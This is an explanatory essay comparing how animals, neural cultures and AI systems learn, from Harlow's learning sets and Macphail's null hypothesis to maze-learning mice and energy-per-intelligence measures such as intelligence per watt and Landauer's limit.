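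Harlow gave his monkeys 344 of these problems. *Role of Reinforcement in Discrimination Learning Set in Monkeys* (Medin, 1972) reports that they chose correctly on 52% of second trials in the first eight problems, hardly better than guessing. Over the last 112 problems they were right more than 90% of the time. Harlow called this improvement a "learning set". The monkeys had already practised moving objects to get food, so learning to do that doesn't explain the improvement. Nor does learning to recognise a feature of the correct objects, which had none in common. The monkeys seemed to have learned a rule, which was to stay with an object that had food and otherwise switch.

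The kind of practice matters as well as the amount. Medin describes monkeys that had 2,000 trials with only six pairs of objects and then did no better than beginners on new problems. Another group practised with four objects in every combination, so an object could be right in one problem and wrong in the next. These monkeys did very well on new objects straight away.

Harlow's measure separates two stages of learning that a simple count of trials would combine. The hundreds of earlier problems are comparable to a language model's pretraining, and accuracy on the second trial of a new problem shows how well the animal can then learn from a single example. A monkey that has finished its 344 problems counts as a very fast learner only if we exclude the thousands of trials it spent on them.

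By the 1960s, psychologists were using learning sets to rank species. As most people expected, rhesus monkeys ranked above squirrel monkeys, which ranked above cats, and rats were near the bottom. But nearly all the problems were visual, and rodents learn about smells more readily than about sights or sounds, according to *Learning Set Formation and Reversal Learning in Mice*. The paper cites an experiment in which rats that had practised on many problems did far better than rats that had practised just as much on one. Some researchers think that rodents merely drop bad habits, such as always going left, and don't learn a general rule. Even so, the rats' low rank reflects the use of visual problems at least as much as their ability to learn.

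### Macphail's null hypothesis

Euan Macphail, a psychologist at the University of York, argued in the 1980s that the same problem affected the whole field. He had reviewed the experiments on vertebrates and found no convincing evidence that any non-human species was more intelligent than another. *The comparative psychology of intelligence* (Macphail, 1987) recommended accepting the null hypothesis that non-human vertebrates do not differ in intelligence, in kind or in degree.

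Macphail's argument starts from the many reasons an animal may fail a test. It may not want the reward much, may not see the difference between the objects, or may lack the hands the task requires. Psychologists call these contextual variables. Nobody can make them equal across species, because there is no way to check that a goldfish and a rat are equally hungry. But a tester can vary them and see whether the animal still fails. If a species fails when slightly, moderately and very hungry, hunger probably isn't the reason. Macphail pointed out that researchers rarely did this, and that species had often turned out to have abilities that earlier experiments seemed to rule out.

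When researchers cut rats' reward for running down an alley from 256 food pellets to 16, the rats soon ran more slowly than rats that had only ever received 16. Goldfish whose reward fell from 40 worms to 4 kept swimming at the same speed. The psychologist M. E. Bitterman concluded that rats form expectations and can be disappointed, while fish only connect a situation with a response.

Bitterman's later work undermined this conclusion. His goldfish first saw pairs of features, such as a horizontal line on a red background. If they then learned that red meant food, they were quicker to learn that the horizontal line meant food too. They must have connected the line with the colour, which he had thought fish couldn't do. And rats don't always show the effect that Bitterman had attributed to disappointment. In several experiments, rats whose reward changed from strong to weak sugar water did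 not become slower than rats that had only received the weak kind.

A second case concerns memory for places. In a radial maze, food lies at the ends of several arms, and an efficient animal avoids the arms it has already emptied. Pigeons did much worse than rats in a 1981 study. Four years later, other researchers made fairly small changes to the maze and training, and their pigeons did as well as the rats had.

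Macphail made an exception for people, whose superior intelligence he attributed to an inborn ability to learn language. He suggested that other vertebrates solve problems largely by associating events, which lets them detect causes. Every environment has causes and effects, so a fish and a monkey could have inherited the same method even though they live very differently.

### Objections to the null hypothesis

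Macphail's critics object that failing to find a difference is weak evidence that none exists, because experiments on small groups of animals can easily miss a real one. His standard of proof, repeated reports of a species failing a task under varied conditions, was also hard to meet. Thomas, in *Overcoming contextual variables, negative results, and Macphail's null hypothesis*, replied that this standard was unfair because failures are difficult to publish. Journal editors are likely to suspect that the experimenter used the wrong procedure.

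Research on birds also challenges the null hypothesis. *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence* (2020) argues that bird species differ in intelligence and that association alone can't explain some of their behaviour. The second claim counts against Macphail's account of how animals solve problems, which he offered more tentatively than the null hypothesis.

Colombo and Scarf (2020) propose a compromise in *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?* They agree with Macphail that no vertebrate species has been shown to lack a kind of ability that others have. But they think species differ in degree, mainly in how much a tester has to adjust the task before the animal succeeds. For example, if chimpanzees learned a rule under almost any conditions, while pigeons learned it only with the right pictures, spacing and reward, both species would have the ability,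 but it would be more robust in chimpanzees.

That difference should count as part of intelligence, since an animal in the wild has nobody to adjust its problems. Counting the adjustments also helps with a weakness in Macphail's position. A defender of the null hypothesis can always blame a failure on some untried condition, so it is hard to say when to stop searching, but counting makes the search itself informative. The same applies to AI systems such as GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score on ARC-AGI-3 depended heavily on two settings in the harness.

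### Self-control in 36 species

*The comparative science of "self-control"* describes a much larger comparison from 2014, in which Evan MacLean and colleagues tested 567 animals from 36 species on two tasks. They measured success after a short period of training, which avoids some of the problems of comparing learning speeds.

In the cylinder task, an animal first learned to take food from an opaque tube by reaching in at the end. The researchers then replaced it with a transparent tube, and the animal had to resist reaching straight for the visible food and hitting the wall of the tube. In the other task, A-not-B, the animal repeatedly found food in one container, then watched the experimenter move the food to another. It failed if it searched the first container.

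Absolute brain volume was the best predictor of success across species, and social group size was a poor one. This looks like the ranking by brain size that earlier experiments had not produced. But *The comparative science of "self-control"* objects that the tasks provide little evidence about the evolution of self-control, a term researchers often use for giving up a small reward now to get a larger one later. Stopping an arm or beak from moving towards visible food is a much simpler ability.

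Later experiments also found small-brained animals that do well on the cylinder task. *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* reports that the three birds match great apes, although a raven's brain weighs about 15 grams and a chimpanzee's nearly 400. *High level of self-control ability in a small passerine bird* reports strong results for a songbird with a far smaller brain than a raven's. Brain volume may be a poor measure for comparing such different animals, since birds' brains have much more densely packed neurons than apes' brains do.

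The two tasks give somewhat different results about which animals have self-control. *Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals* reanalysed the 2014 results and found that monkeys and apes were the only group to do better than chance on A-not-B, where an animal choosing at random among three containers would be right a third of the time. Brain size was related to performance only within this group. The analysis had 14 species of monkeys and apes but only three of birds and one of rodents, so it is weak evidence about birds and rodents in general, but it is still a good reason not to treat the original result as a rule for all animals. A 2025 review, *Inhibitory control tests in non‐human animals*, calls the link between brain size and cognitive ability "highly controversial", despite supporting results from carnivores and dog breeds.

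### Ten drops of water

Within a single species, the speed of learning can vary greatly from one task to another. In *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration*, Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues (2021) let mice explore a dark maze with 63 junctions and 64 dead ends. For seven hours, each mouse could move freely between its cage and the maze through a tunnel, and nobody trained or handled it. Ten of the twenty mice were thirsty, and for them one dead end had a spout that gave a drop of water and then stayed off for 90 seconds.

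All ten thirsty mice found the water within about 33 minutes. At first a trip from the entrance to the spout could take hundreds of steps between junctions, but the shortest route took six. The rate of wrong turns fell by almost two-thirds over the first ten or so rewards, and late in the night about three-quarters of trips were perfect. At least five mice improved suddenly. One had been collecting water for over half an hour when it abruptly became five times as likely to take long, direct routes to the spout from elsewhere in the maze.

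Rosenberg and colleagues tested whether the mice were following their own scent trails. After four mice had learned the route, the researchers turned the maze through 180 degrees so that any scent marks would lead to the wrong end. Three of the four still went to the water first, and the fourth visited the wrong place only once before finding it. The mice could therefore find the water without scent marks, at least by that stage.

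We can compare this with ordinary laboratory tasks by measuring what the animal learns in bits. Each of the six junctions on the route offers three choices, counting the way back, so the route contains

$$\log_2 3^6 \approx 9.5\ \text{bits}$$

and the mice learn most of it from about ten rewards. In a standard laboratory task, a mouse turns a small wheel left or right depending on where a picture appears. A perfect performance would require at most one bit. According to Meister, mice need about 10,000 trials to level off at 85% correct, which corresponds to

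$$1 + 0.85\log_2 0.85 + 0.15\log_2 0.15 \approx 0.39\ \text{bits}$$

Dividing the information by the number of trials gives the rates in this table, which uses Meister's figures for the other tasks.

| Learner and task | Information learned | Trials or rewards | Bits per trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rat learns to fear a sound paired with a shock | 1 bit | 1 | 1 |
| Cat learns to open a puzzle box | 8 bits | 5–20 | 0.4–1.6 |
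| Mouse learns the route to water | 9.5 bits | 10 | 0.95 |
| Monkey learns to reach to one of eight places on a signal | up to 24 bits | 8,500 | under 0.003 |
| Golfer turns professional | 11 bits | 180,000 | 0.00006 |
| Mouse learns to turn a wheel towards a picture | 0.39 bits | 10,000 | 0.00004 |
| Rat learns to tap twice, 0.7 seconds apart | 0.55 bits | 14,000 | 0.00004 |

The mouse's two rates differ by a factor of more than 20,000. Complexity can't explain the difference, because the wheel task is much simpler than the other one. Animals learn quickly when a task involves something they do in nature, such as finding food, escaping or avoiding danger, and slowly when the connection between signal and action is arbitrary.

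Meister suggests that a mouse is slow to learn an arbitrary connection because it finds the connection hard to believe. If the connection initially seems a thousand times less plausible than a natural one, the mouse would need evidence a thousand times stronger. But this explains less than it seems to, because evidence from separate trials multiplies. If each trial doubled the odds in favour of the connection, ten extra trials would make up for a factor of a thousand. The mouse would need thousands of trials only if it got very little evidence from each one, perhaps because it hardly noticed the relevant events. Meister also suggests that the brain has to represent those events in a suitable form before it can connect them quickly. Some of these representations may be inborn, and others may take a lot of experience to develop.

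Counting rewards also leaves out most of a mouse's experience in the maze. A mouse makes about 2,000 turning decisions an hour, and it learned the route in roughly an hour. Its rate is therefore about 0.005 bits per decision. That is over 100 times as fast as in the wheel task, rather than the 20,000 times found by counting rewards. The unrewarded decisions matter because mice learn from exploring even when they find nothing. In Zheng, Guimarães and colleagues (2026), *Rapid spatial cognition in mice, with and without neocortex and hippocampus*, computer models of mice in a three-dimensional maze suggested that much of the learning took place before the first reward.

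Zheng and colleagues also tested mutant mice that lacked the neocortex and hippocampus, the parts of the brain that researchers usually credit with fast learning and memory. These mice could still learn a complex route within hours, apply what they had learned to similar problems and remember it for weeks. They started to learn later than normal mice because they explored less efficiently. Quick maze learning is therefore poor evidence of a large or advanced brain.

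### Fewer rewards, same learning

Even when the animal and the task are the same, the number of trials needed to learn depends on their timing. Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, taught thirsty mice that a short tone meant sugar water was coming. A mouse had learned this once it began to lick between the tone and the reward. Separate groups got the same tone and reward but waited different lengths of time between trials.

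| Wait between trials | Trials needed to learn | Approximate total time |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 176 | 88 minutes |
| 60 seconds | 94 | 94 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 16.7 | 84 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 8.8 | 88 minutes |
| 1 hour | 3.6 | 216 minutes |

For waits of up to ten minutes, the number of trials was close to

$$n \approx \frac{90\ \text{minutes}}{\text{time between rewards}}$$

Mice that got one-tenth as many rewards per hour as other mice learned as much in an hour, so the number of trials they needed fell in proportion to the wait between trials. This rule failed when the wait was an hour, where it predicted 1.3 trials and the mice needed 3.6. The pattern was similar when a shock followed the tone, and mice that waited three times as long learned in a third as many trials.

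Burke and colleagues checked several other explanations. Mice with ten-minute waits had only six trials a day, so they might have learned more from each because they were fresher or had more nights to absorb it. But another group with six trials a day, one minute apart, learned slowly, and staying in the apparatus for another 55 minutes afterwards didn't help much. Extra tones that predicted nothing had no clear effect on mice with ten-minute waits, nor did most of the extra rewards. When these mice got chocolate milk between trials, they learned about the sugar water in 12 trials, far fewer than the roughly 27 expected if every reward counted equally.

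They favour the explanation that the brain traces each reward back to what came before it, and learns more from a reward when that kind of reward is rare. Standard models of learning, including many used in AI, instead update by one step each time a signal is paired with a reward, so taking away nine out of ten rewards should slow their learning a great deal.

This result casts doubt on trial counts as a measure of sample efficiency in animals. By that measure, mice with ten-minute waits were more than ten times as efficient as mice with one-minute waits, although both groups were the same kind of mouse learning the same thing. A typical learning program gets as much from an example whether the next one arrives a second or an hour later. An experimenter could therefore change the measured efficiency of mice relative to a machine tenfold by changing the mice's schedule.

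Timing may also explain some of the difference between the maze and the wheel task, because the spout in the maze gave water at most once every 90 seconds, while wheel trials can be a few seconds apart. If the same rule applied to these tasks, timing would account for a factor of perhaps ten or twenty, leaving most of the difference unexplained.

### What a learning speed describes

A learning speed describes a learner and a task together, under particular conditions. If $n(L, T, c, s)$ is the number of trials that learner $L$ needs to reach skill level $s$ on task $T$ under conditions $c$, a fair comparison would give each learner the conditions that suit it best:

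$$n^*(L, T, s) = \min_c\, n(L, T, c, s)$$

Macphail's method of varying hunger, rewards and equipment is in effect a search for this minimum. The search is never complete, so the result is an upper limit on how many trials the learner needs.

Finding the minimum would still rank learners on only one task. Learning to choose between two pictures took from 177 trials for spider monkeys to 1,260 in one chimpanzee study, a factor of about seven. Learning rates for mice vary by a factor of thousands across tasks. Comparing two species on a single task is therefore likely to show more about how well the task suits each of them than about any general difference in intelligence.

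*Learning set formation and conceptualization* (Thomas, 2012) quotes Harlow's definition of a learning set as learning to learn "efficiently in the situations the animal frequently encounters". An average over many kinds of situation would be a better basis for ranking species, but someone has to choose the situations, and that choice affects the ranking because pictures favour monkeys, smells favour rats, and tunnels favour mice.

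Under Chollet's formula, a mouse would get less credit for its speed in the maze, because burrowing animals evolved to move through tunnels and that counts as a prior. This is the right kind of correction, but nobody knows how many bits to subtract. Bitterman's more practical proposal was to compare how species respond to changes in a task, rather than their scores. Researchers could test, for instance, whether longer waits between rewards help pigeons as much as mice. Such tests would show how species learn alike or differently, but wouldn't rank them.

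### Animal tests for AI agents

*The Animal-AI Environment* (2019) introduced a simulated arena for testing AI on tasks taken from animal experiments. An agent looks for food among walls, ramps, boxes and transparent barriers. In a detour task, for example, the agent can see the food but has to move away from it to get around a barrier, much as an animal does in the cylinder task.

The arena was the basis of a 2019 competition, the Animal-AI Olympics. Entrants knew what kinds of object to expect and could build their own training arenas, but the organisers kept the test tasks secret, which made it harder to raise a score by practising the exact tasks. Every agent had the same simulated body and reward, which removed some contextual variables, but agents still differed in what they had learned before the test.

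In 2022 Konstantinos Voudouris and colleagues compared 30 AI agents from the competition with 52 children aged six to ten, who played the same tasks as a video game. The two groups did about equally well at simple navigation, but the children did much better on detours, on working out where food must be by ruling out other places, and on remembering that hidden food still exists. Both groups did poorly at using objects as tools. Children of all ages tested also outperformed the competition's two best agents.

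The children had years of experience with real objects, while most of the agents had learned only in simulated arenas. The comparison therefore fairly tests what each could do, but it doesn't show which would learn faster from the same experience. The low scores on tool use are also hard to interpret, because a child who can easily use a stick may still find it awkward to push a block with arrow keys. Macphail would have wanted to try other controls before drawing a conclusion.

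*The Animal-AI Environment* (2023) describes a newer version for both psychologists and AI researchers, with several ready-made agents as starting points. In 2024 another team gave the tasks to large language models that could process images, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models completed some tasks without special training, but children did better. Those models are more than two years behind the best of December 2026, so their results don't show how well AI would do now. GPT-6 Astra's success on unfamiliar games suggests that a current model would do considerably better, although those games wait for each move and take place on a flat grid.

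### Neurons that play Pong

*In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* describes DishBrain, a system for studying learning in neurons outside an animal. Researchers grew human or rodent neurons on a chip covered with electrodes and connected them to a simple version of the video game Pong. Some electrodes signalled where the ball was, and the activity of neurons in other areas moved the paddle. The neurons received a predictable signal after a hit and random stimulation after a miss. The experiment was based on the theory that neurons organise themselves to make their input more predictable, which here should mean missing the ball less often.

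The paper reports signs of learning within five minutes of play, which did not appear in control conditions. The cultures improved only modestly and never came close to playing well. The words "sentience" and "intelligence" drew strong criticism, including a 2023 reply in which a group of neuroscientists argued that the results justified neither term. A change in how often a culture hits the ball can be learning without implying that the culture feels anything.

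*Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures* (2025) compared human and mouse neural cultures with DQN, A2C and PPO, three well-known reinforcement learning programs, which learn by trial and error from rewards. The cultures learned more than the programs when both were limited to the same amount of real time.

That limit is reasonable for measuring how quickly each learner starts to improve, but it strongly affects the result because these programs normally practise for much longer. DeepMind's DQN beat a professional games tester at the Atari version of Pong in 2015, after about 38 days' worth of play on that game alone. The cultures are ahead in the first few minutes, but no culture has reached that level of skill, so the learning curves cross somewhere in between. The comparison also leaves out programs designed to learn from little data, such as EfficientZero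 V2.

The cultures and the programs also received the game in different forms. The experimenters decided how to turn the ball's position into electrical signals, which neurons would control the paddle, and what would happen after a miss. A different arrangement might have helped the cultures or prevented them from learning. A program's performance can also depend on whether it receives the screen as an image or as a few numbers. The cultures' advantage is therefore evidence only about the first minutes of one simplified game, compared with programs designed for much longer training.

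## Energy cost: brains, machines and intelligence per watt

Researchers are interested in living neurons partly because they use little energy. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, while a single data-centre chip can draw 1,000 watts. Companies train large models on thousands of these chips at once. Some researchers therefore want to judge intelligence by how much a system achieves with the energy it uses.

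A system uses energy once to learn, and then uses more each time it performs a task. Comparing a brain's 20 watts with a training run mixes these two uses, because an adult's brain has already done most of its learning.

Price is a poor guide to energy use. Meta reports that it trained Llama 3.1 405B, its largest model of 2024, for 30.84 million chip-hours on chips rated at 700 watts. At full power, that is about 21,600 megawatt-hours. The electricity would cost $2.2 million at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, but renting the chips at $2 an hour would cost over $60 million. Prices can also fall for reasons unrelated to energy, such as a discount. The price of solving an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle fell 390-fold in a year, mainly because newer systems ran fewer attempts in parallel, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026). Running fewer attempts probably did save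 energy, but nobody can tell how much from the price.

### Where the brain's 20 watts go

According to *The Natural Science Underlying Big History*, the brain needs about 400 kilocalories a day, which works out at 19 watts. It makes up 2% of an adult's weight but uses about 20% of the body's energy, so the whole body uses roughly 100 watts.

The brain uses only part of its energy for signalling. After a neuron fires, molecular pumps restore the balance of sodium and potassium across its membrane, and signalling stops if an experimenter blocks them. *Non-signalling energy use in the developing rat brain* (Engl, Jolivet and colleagues, 2016) reports from earlier work that about 45% of the brain's baseline energy use doesn't depend on these pumps. Of the brain's roughly 20 watts, that leaves about 11 for signalling and 9 for upkeep.

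Engl and colleagues blocked one process at a time in thin slices of young rats' brains and measured how much oxygen use fell, to find out what the upkeep consists of. Rebuilding two kinds of filament in the cells' internal skeleton took 25% and 22% of the energy, and making fats took most of another 18%. The slices were doing almost no signalling, so these shares would be smaller in a living brain.

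Other estimates divide the total differently. *The restless brain* gives 60–80% for signalling. *Tackling Dysfunction of Mitochondrial Bioenergetics in the Brain* gives 70% in grey matter, which contains most of the connections between neurons, and 20% in white matter, which is mainly long-distance fibres. The disagreement is partly about what counts as signalling. At least half of the brain's energy maintains the voltages that keep neurons ready to fire, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take To Think?* (2025). *Tackling Dysfunction* counts that energy as signalling, but it could equally count as upkeep.

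None of these figures measures the energy used for thinking alone. Quanta Magazine describes a review by the neuroscientist Sharna Jamadar and her colleagues, who found that the brain uses only about 5% more energy during effortful tasks than at rest, or about one extra watt. But a resting brain is also planning, remembering and regulating the body, so the energy used for intelligence is somewhere between one watt and the brain's total of 20 watts.

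Moving information seems to take far more energy than processing it. *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use* estimates that computation in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, uses 0.1 watts, while long-distance communication uses 3.5 watts. The imbalance can be even greater in computers. Adding two numbers takes about 20 femtojoules (20 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules), while fetching them from memory can take 64,000 times as much, according to *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs*.

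Human neurons use roughly as much energy as those of rodents and other primates. *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* (Herculano-Houzel, 2011) found that energy use per neuron varied by only 40% across six rodent and primate species, including humans. A human brain uses more energy than a mouse's mainly because it has about 1,200 times as many neurons.

### Raising a person and training a model

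OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, objected to the usual comparison at an event in New Delhi on 20 February 2026. "It also takes a lot of energy to train a human," he said (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI’s massive electricity usage*). He counted twenty years of food and added the evolution of the 100 billion people who have ever lived. Industry leaders and sustainability advocates criticized the remark, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Altman’s AI Energy Comparison to Human Development Draws Flak* (2026).

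A brain running at 20 watts for twenty years, or about 175,000 hours, uses 3.5 megawatt-hours. A whole body at 100 watts uses 17.5 megawatt-hours, though the true figure is somewhat lower because small children eat less than adults.

Companies rarely publish the energy they use for training, but we can estimate it by dividing the computation by the FLOP that the chips perform per joule. Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, assume 2.5 × 10¹¹ FLOP per joule, and Meta's figures for Llama imply about 5 × 10¹¹. Training DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash took about 4.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would use between 2,400 and 4,800 megawatt-hours at those rates.

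| Learner | Energy of learning, in megawatt-hours | Compared with a brain |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, a small model from 2023 | 2 | 0.6 |
| Human brain, 20 years | 3.5 | 1 |
| Whole person, 20 years | 17.5 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, 2026 | 2,400–4,800 | 700–1,400 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, 2024 | 21,600 | 6,200 |
| A run of 10²⁶ FLOP at Llama's efficiency | 56,000 | 16,000 |

The figures for models cover only the chips and the final training run, and would be higher if they included cooling, other equipment and earlier experiments. Altman is right that people's learning takes energy too, but a large model needs hundreds or thousands of times as much.

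Including the energy used during human evolution doesn't close the gap between brains and machines. If 100 billion people each had a brain that used 3.5 megawatt-hours, the total would be 350 billion megawatt-hours. All of the roughly 8 billion people now alive inherited the results, so each person's share is about 44 megawatt-hours. Language models also inherited the results of human evolution, because they learn from text that people wrote, so a comparison that counts this energy for humans should count at least some of it for machines.

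### The energy of one answer

Altman thinks the fair comparison is between a person and a trained model answering the same question. He said AI has "probably" already caught up on that basis. In June 2025 he had put the average ChatGPT query at 0.34 watt-hours. Two months later Google reported 0.24 watt-hours for the median text prompt to its Gemini apps. A brain uses 0.34 watt-hours in 61 seconds and 0.24 watt-hours in 43 seconds.

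Whether a person could do the same work in 43 seconds depends on the question. Someone might need ten minutes to write a reply that Gemini can produce from one prompt.

| What counts | Energy in joules |
|---|---|
| The person's whole body | 60,000 |
| The person's brain | 12,000 |
| Extra brain energy for mental effort | 600 |
| Gemini, including idle machines and cooling | 864 |
| Gemini, active AI chips only | 360 |

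Gemini uses about a fourteenth as much energy as the brain. If only the extra energy each uses for the task is counted, Gemini still uses less, but by less than a factor of two. On a question that takes someone ten seconds, the person uses less energy than Gemini by either method, at 200 joules for the whole brain or 10 for the extra effort. Altman's claim is therefore plausible for written work that takes a person several minutes, but not for every question.

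Altman's estimate is also for ordinary prompts. A 2026 model may reason for hours on a hard problem, and a single 700-watt chip uses as much energy in one hour as a brain does in 35 hours. Quiroz-Gutierrez points out that Altman published the estimate before GPT-5 came out, and that different kinds of request need different amounts of energy.

### Operations per joule

Another way to compare brains with chips is to estimate how much computation would be enough to do what a brain does. The standard attempt is *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), for which the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts. He gives most weight to a method based on the brain's mechanisms. He estimates that 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross the brain's synapses each second and allows 1 to 100 FLOP for each, which gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per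 second. He thinks 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is more likely than not to be enough, given the right software.

If the brain's work is worth 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, it gets

$$\frac{10^{15}\ \text{FLOP/s}}{20\ \text{W}} = 5 \times 10^{13}\ \text{FLOP per joule}$$

NVIDIA's 2022 H100 chip performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at 700 watts, or 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP per joule. The brain would then be 35 times as efficient. The newer B200 performs about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at 1,000 watts. It is four times as fast with 4-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, and 4-bit numbers are accurate enough for running many models.

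| Brain's FLOP per second | Brain's advantage over H100 | Over B200, 16-bit | Over B200, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| 10¹⁵ | 35 | 22 | 6 |
| 10¹⁷ | 3,500 | 2,200 | 560 |

The uncertainty about the brain's efficiency is much larger than the difference between the chips. At the bottom of Carlsmith's range, even the H100 is more efficient than a brain. Popular comparisons often use a single high figure. IFLScience, for example, quotes Advait Madhavan of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, who put the brain at 10¹⁸ operations per second, which would make it 35,000 times as efficient as an H100.

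Carlsmith estimates how much computation would be enough to match the brain's performance, which doesn't imply that the brain itself performs FLOP. A better program might need less. He also assumes that memory and communication don't limit performance, although they account for much of the energy that real chips use. The chips' figures are peak rates, and large training runs often achieve less than half of them.

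### Intelligence per watt

A more direct approach is to measure answers instead of operations. Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligence per Watt*, define their measure as

$$\text{intelligence per watt} = \frac{\text{average accuracy}}{\text{average power in watts}}$$

Researchers tested more than 20 small models to find out whether models on people's own computers could take over work from data centres. They used about a million questions, half from real conversations with ChatGPT and most of the rest from a collection of reasoning problems. For questions with a known answer, a model scored 1 if it was right and 0 otherwise. For conversations, it scored 1 if another model judged its reply at least as good as one from a much larger model. Every 50 milliseconds, software measured the power used by the graphics processor or other AI chip running the model, but not by the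 rest of the computer.

| Year | Model and chip | Accuracy | Accuracy per watt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Mixtral 8x7B on NVIDIA Quadro RTX 6000 | 23.2% | 0.00079 |
| 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B on NVIDIA RTX 6000 Ada | 48.7% | 0.00180 |
| 2025 | GPT-OSS-120B on Apple M4 Max | 71.3% | 0.00418 |

Intelligence per watt rose 5.3-fold in two years. Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute a factor of 3.1 to better models, which matches the rise in accuracy from 23.2% to 71.3%, and a factor of 1.7 to better chips, which matches the fall in average power from about 290 watts to 170. But the model and the chip changed together each year, so the comparison can't fully separate their effects. For instance, a new model can change how much power a chip draws.

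This trend can't continue in the same way for long, because accuracy can rise by only another factor of 1.4 before it reaches 100%. After that, the measure could improve only through lower power. Harder questions would leave more room for accuracy to improve, but the new scores wouldn't be comparable with the old ones.

Dividing by watts also leaves out time. Suppose one chip draws 100 watts and answers in 10 seconds, while another draws 50 watts and takes 30 seconds to give the same answer. The second has twice the intelligence per watt but uses 1,500 joules instead of 1,000. Saad-Falcon and colleagues therefore report accuracy per joule as well, which rose 18-fold because newer chips also finish sooner.

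Whether a person or a model looks more efficient can depend on whether the comparison uses watts or joules. A person who got 71.3% of the questions right on 20 watts would have 8.5 times GPT-OSS's accuracy per watt. But if the person took five minutes on each question and the model took 20 seconds, the person would use 6,000 joules per question and the model about 3,400.

*Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) uses the inverse ratio, the power a system needs for a given amount of intelligence. It measures intelligence using a separate measure of task performance, so any fault in that measure also affects the ratio.

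### Useful structure and Landauer's limit

Two proposals from 2026 start from physics instead of test scores. They use a result that Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, published in 1961. Erasing a bit turns two possible states into one, and the lost disorder has to go somewhere, so the process must release some heat. The least possible amount is

$$E_{\min} = k_B T \ln 2$$

where $T$ is the temperature and $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy. At room temperature the minimum is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule could erase up to 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits.

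Djordjevic (2026), in *Intelligence as Useful Structure*, argues that a physical measure of intelligence should count only information that helps a system to predict or control what matters to it. A crystal is highly ordered, but its order doesn't help it do anything. He defines useful structure as

$$C_u = I(M; Z \mid H)$$

Here $M$ is the system's internal state, $Z$ is the part of the future that matters for its goals, and $H$ is the raw record of what it has observed and done in the current episode. $C_u$ is the number of bits that $M$ provides about $Z$ beyond what $H$ already provides. A fishing crew's knowledge of the tides would count towards $C_u$, but a memorised list of old lottery numbers would not.

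Efficiency is the useful structure gained, divided by the work that the system dissipates as heat while learning:

$$I_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\Delta C_u}{W_{\text{diss}}}, \qquad I_{\text{eff}}^{*} = \frac{k_B T \ln 2\; \Delta C_u}{W_{\text{diss}}}$$

The second version compares the work with Landauer's limit. A learner that spent only the minimum energy for each useful bit would score 1.

Djordjevic illustrates this with three simple learners. They see two random bits in each of eight rounds, and only the first bit determines the right action.

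| Learner | What it stores | Useful bits | Bits erased | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule learner | The first bit | 1 | 16 | 0.0625 |
| Table | Both bits | 1 | 24 | 0.0417 |
| Noise learner | The second bit | 0 | 16 | 0 |

The table stores twice as much information as the rule learner, but half of it is irrelevant and doesn't count. Its lower efficiency, though, comes from Djordjevic's assumption that it erases three bits a round while the others erase two. The example illustrates the definition but isn't evidence that real systems with simpler rules learn using less energy.

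A trained model that has stopped learning gains no useful structure, so its efficiency is zero however capable it is. Chollet's formula similarly gives little credit for skills a system already has. Djordjevic avoids calling such a model unintelligent by also reporting its adaptive reach, the average probability that it succeeds across a range of environments. Someone still has to choose those environments, as with any task score. He acknowledges that nobody has a general method for measuring useful structure, and it would be especially hard to measure in a large language model.

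Takahashi and Hayashi propose a similar ratio, with new information about the environment in the numerator, and a second ratio for how much control a system has over its surroundings per joule. Where nobody can measure the information directly, they use compression instead. Their example compares two models from the Pythia family that trained on the same text. The larger one needs 2.98 bits to encode each token of a test text and the smaller one 3.44. Over a billion tokens the larger model saves about 450 million bits, and its training took 4.4 billion joules more, so the gain is

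$$\frac{4.5 \times 10^{8}\ \text{bits}}{4.4 \times 10^{9}\ \text{J}} \approx 0.1\ \text{bits per joule}$$

This figure looks more than 10²¹ times worse than Landauer's limit, but it depends on the length of the test. Over a trillion tokens, the same two models would give 100 bits per joule. Takahashi and Hayashi say that such results depend on convention and are suitable only for comparing systems under the same rules.

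Rules for measuring energy cost have to state which energy counts. Copying data into memory that is already blank can in principle take almost no energy, so a learner could appear to break Landauer's limit if the energy someone else used to blank the memory wasn't counted. A cloud customer who counted only the electricity for the final training run would make the same kind of mistake.

### Does a better chip make a program more intelligent?

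Saad-Falcon and colleagues ran the same models on several chips. The models' accuracy per watt was 1.4 times as high on a B200 as on an Apple M4 Max, and up to 1.78 times as high on a SambaNova chip. Intelligence per watt therefore doesn't measure how intelligent a program is, because moving the program from an M4 Max to a B200 raises the score by 40% without improving any of its answers.

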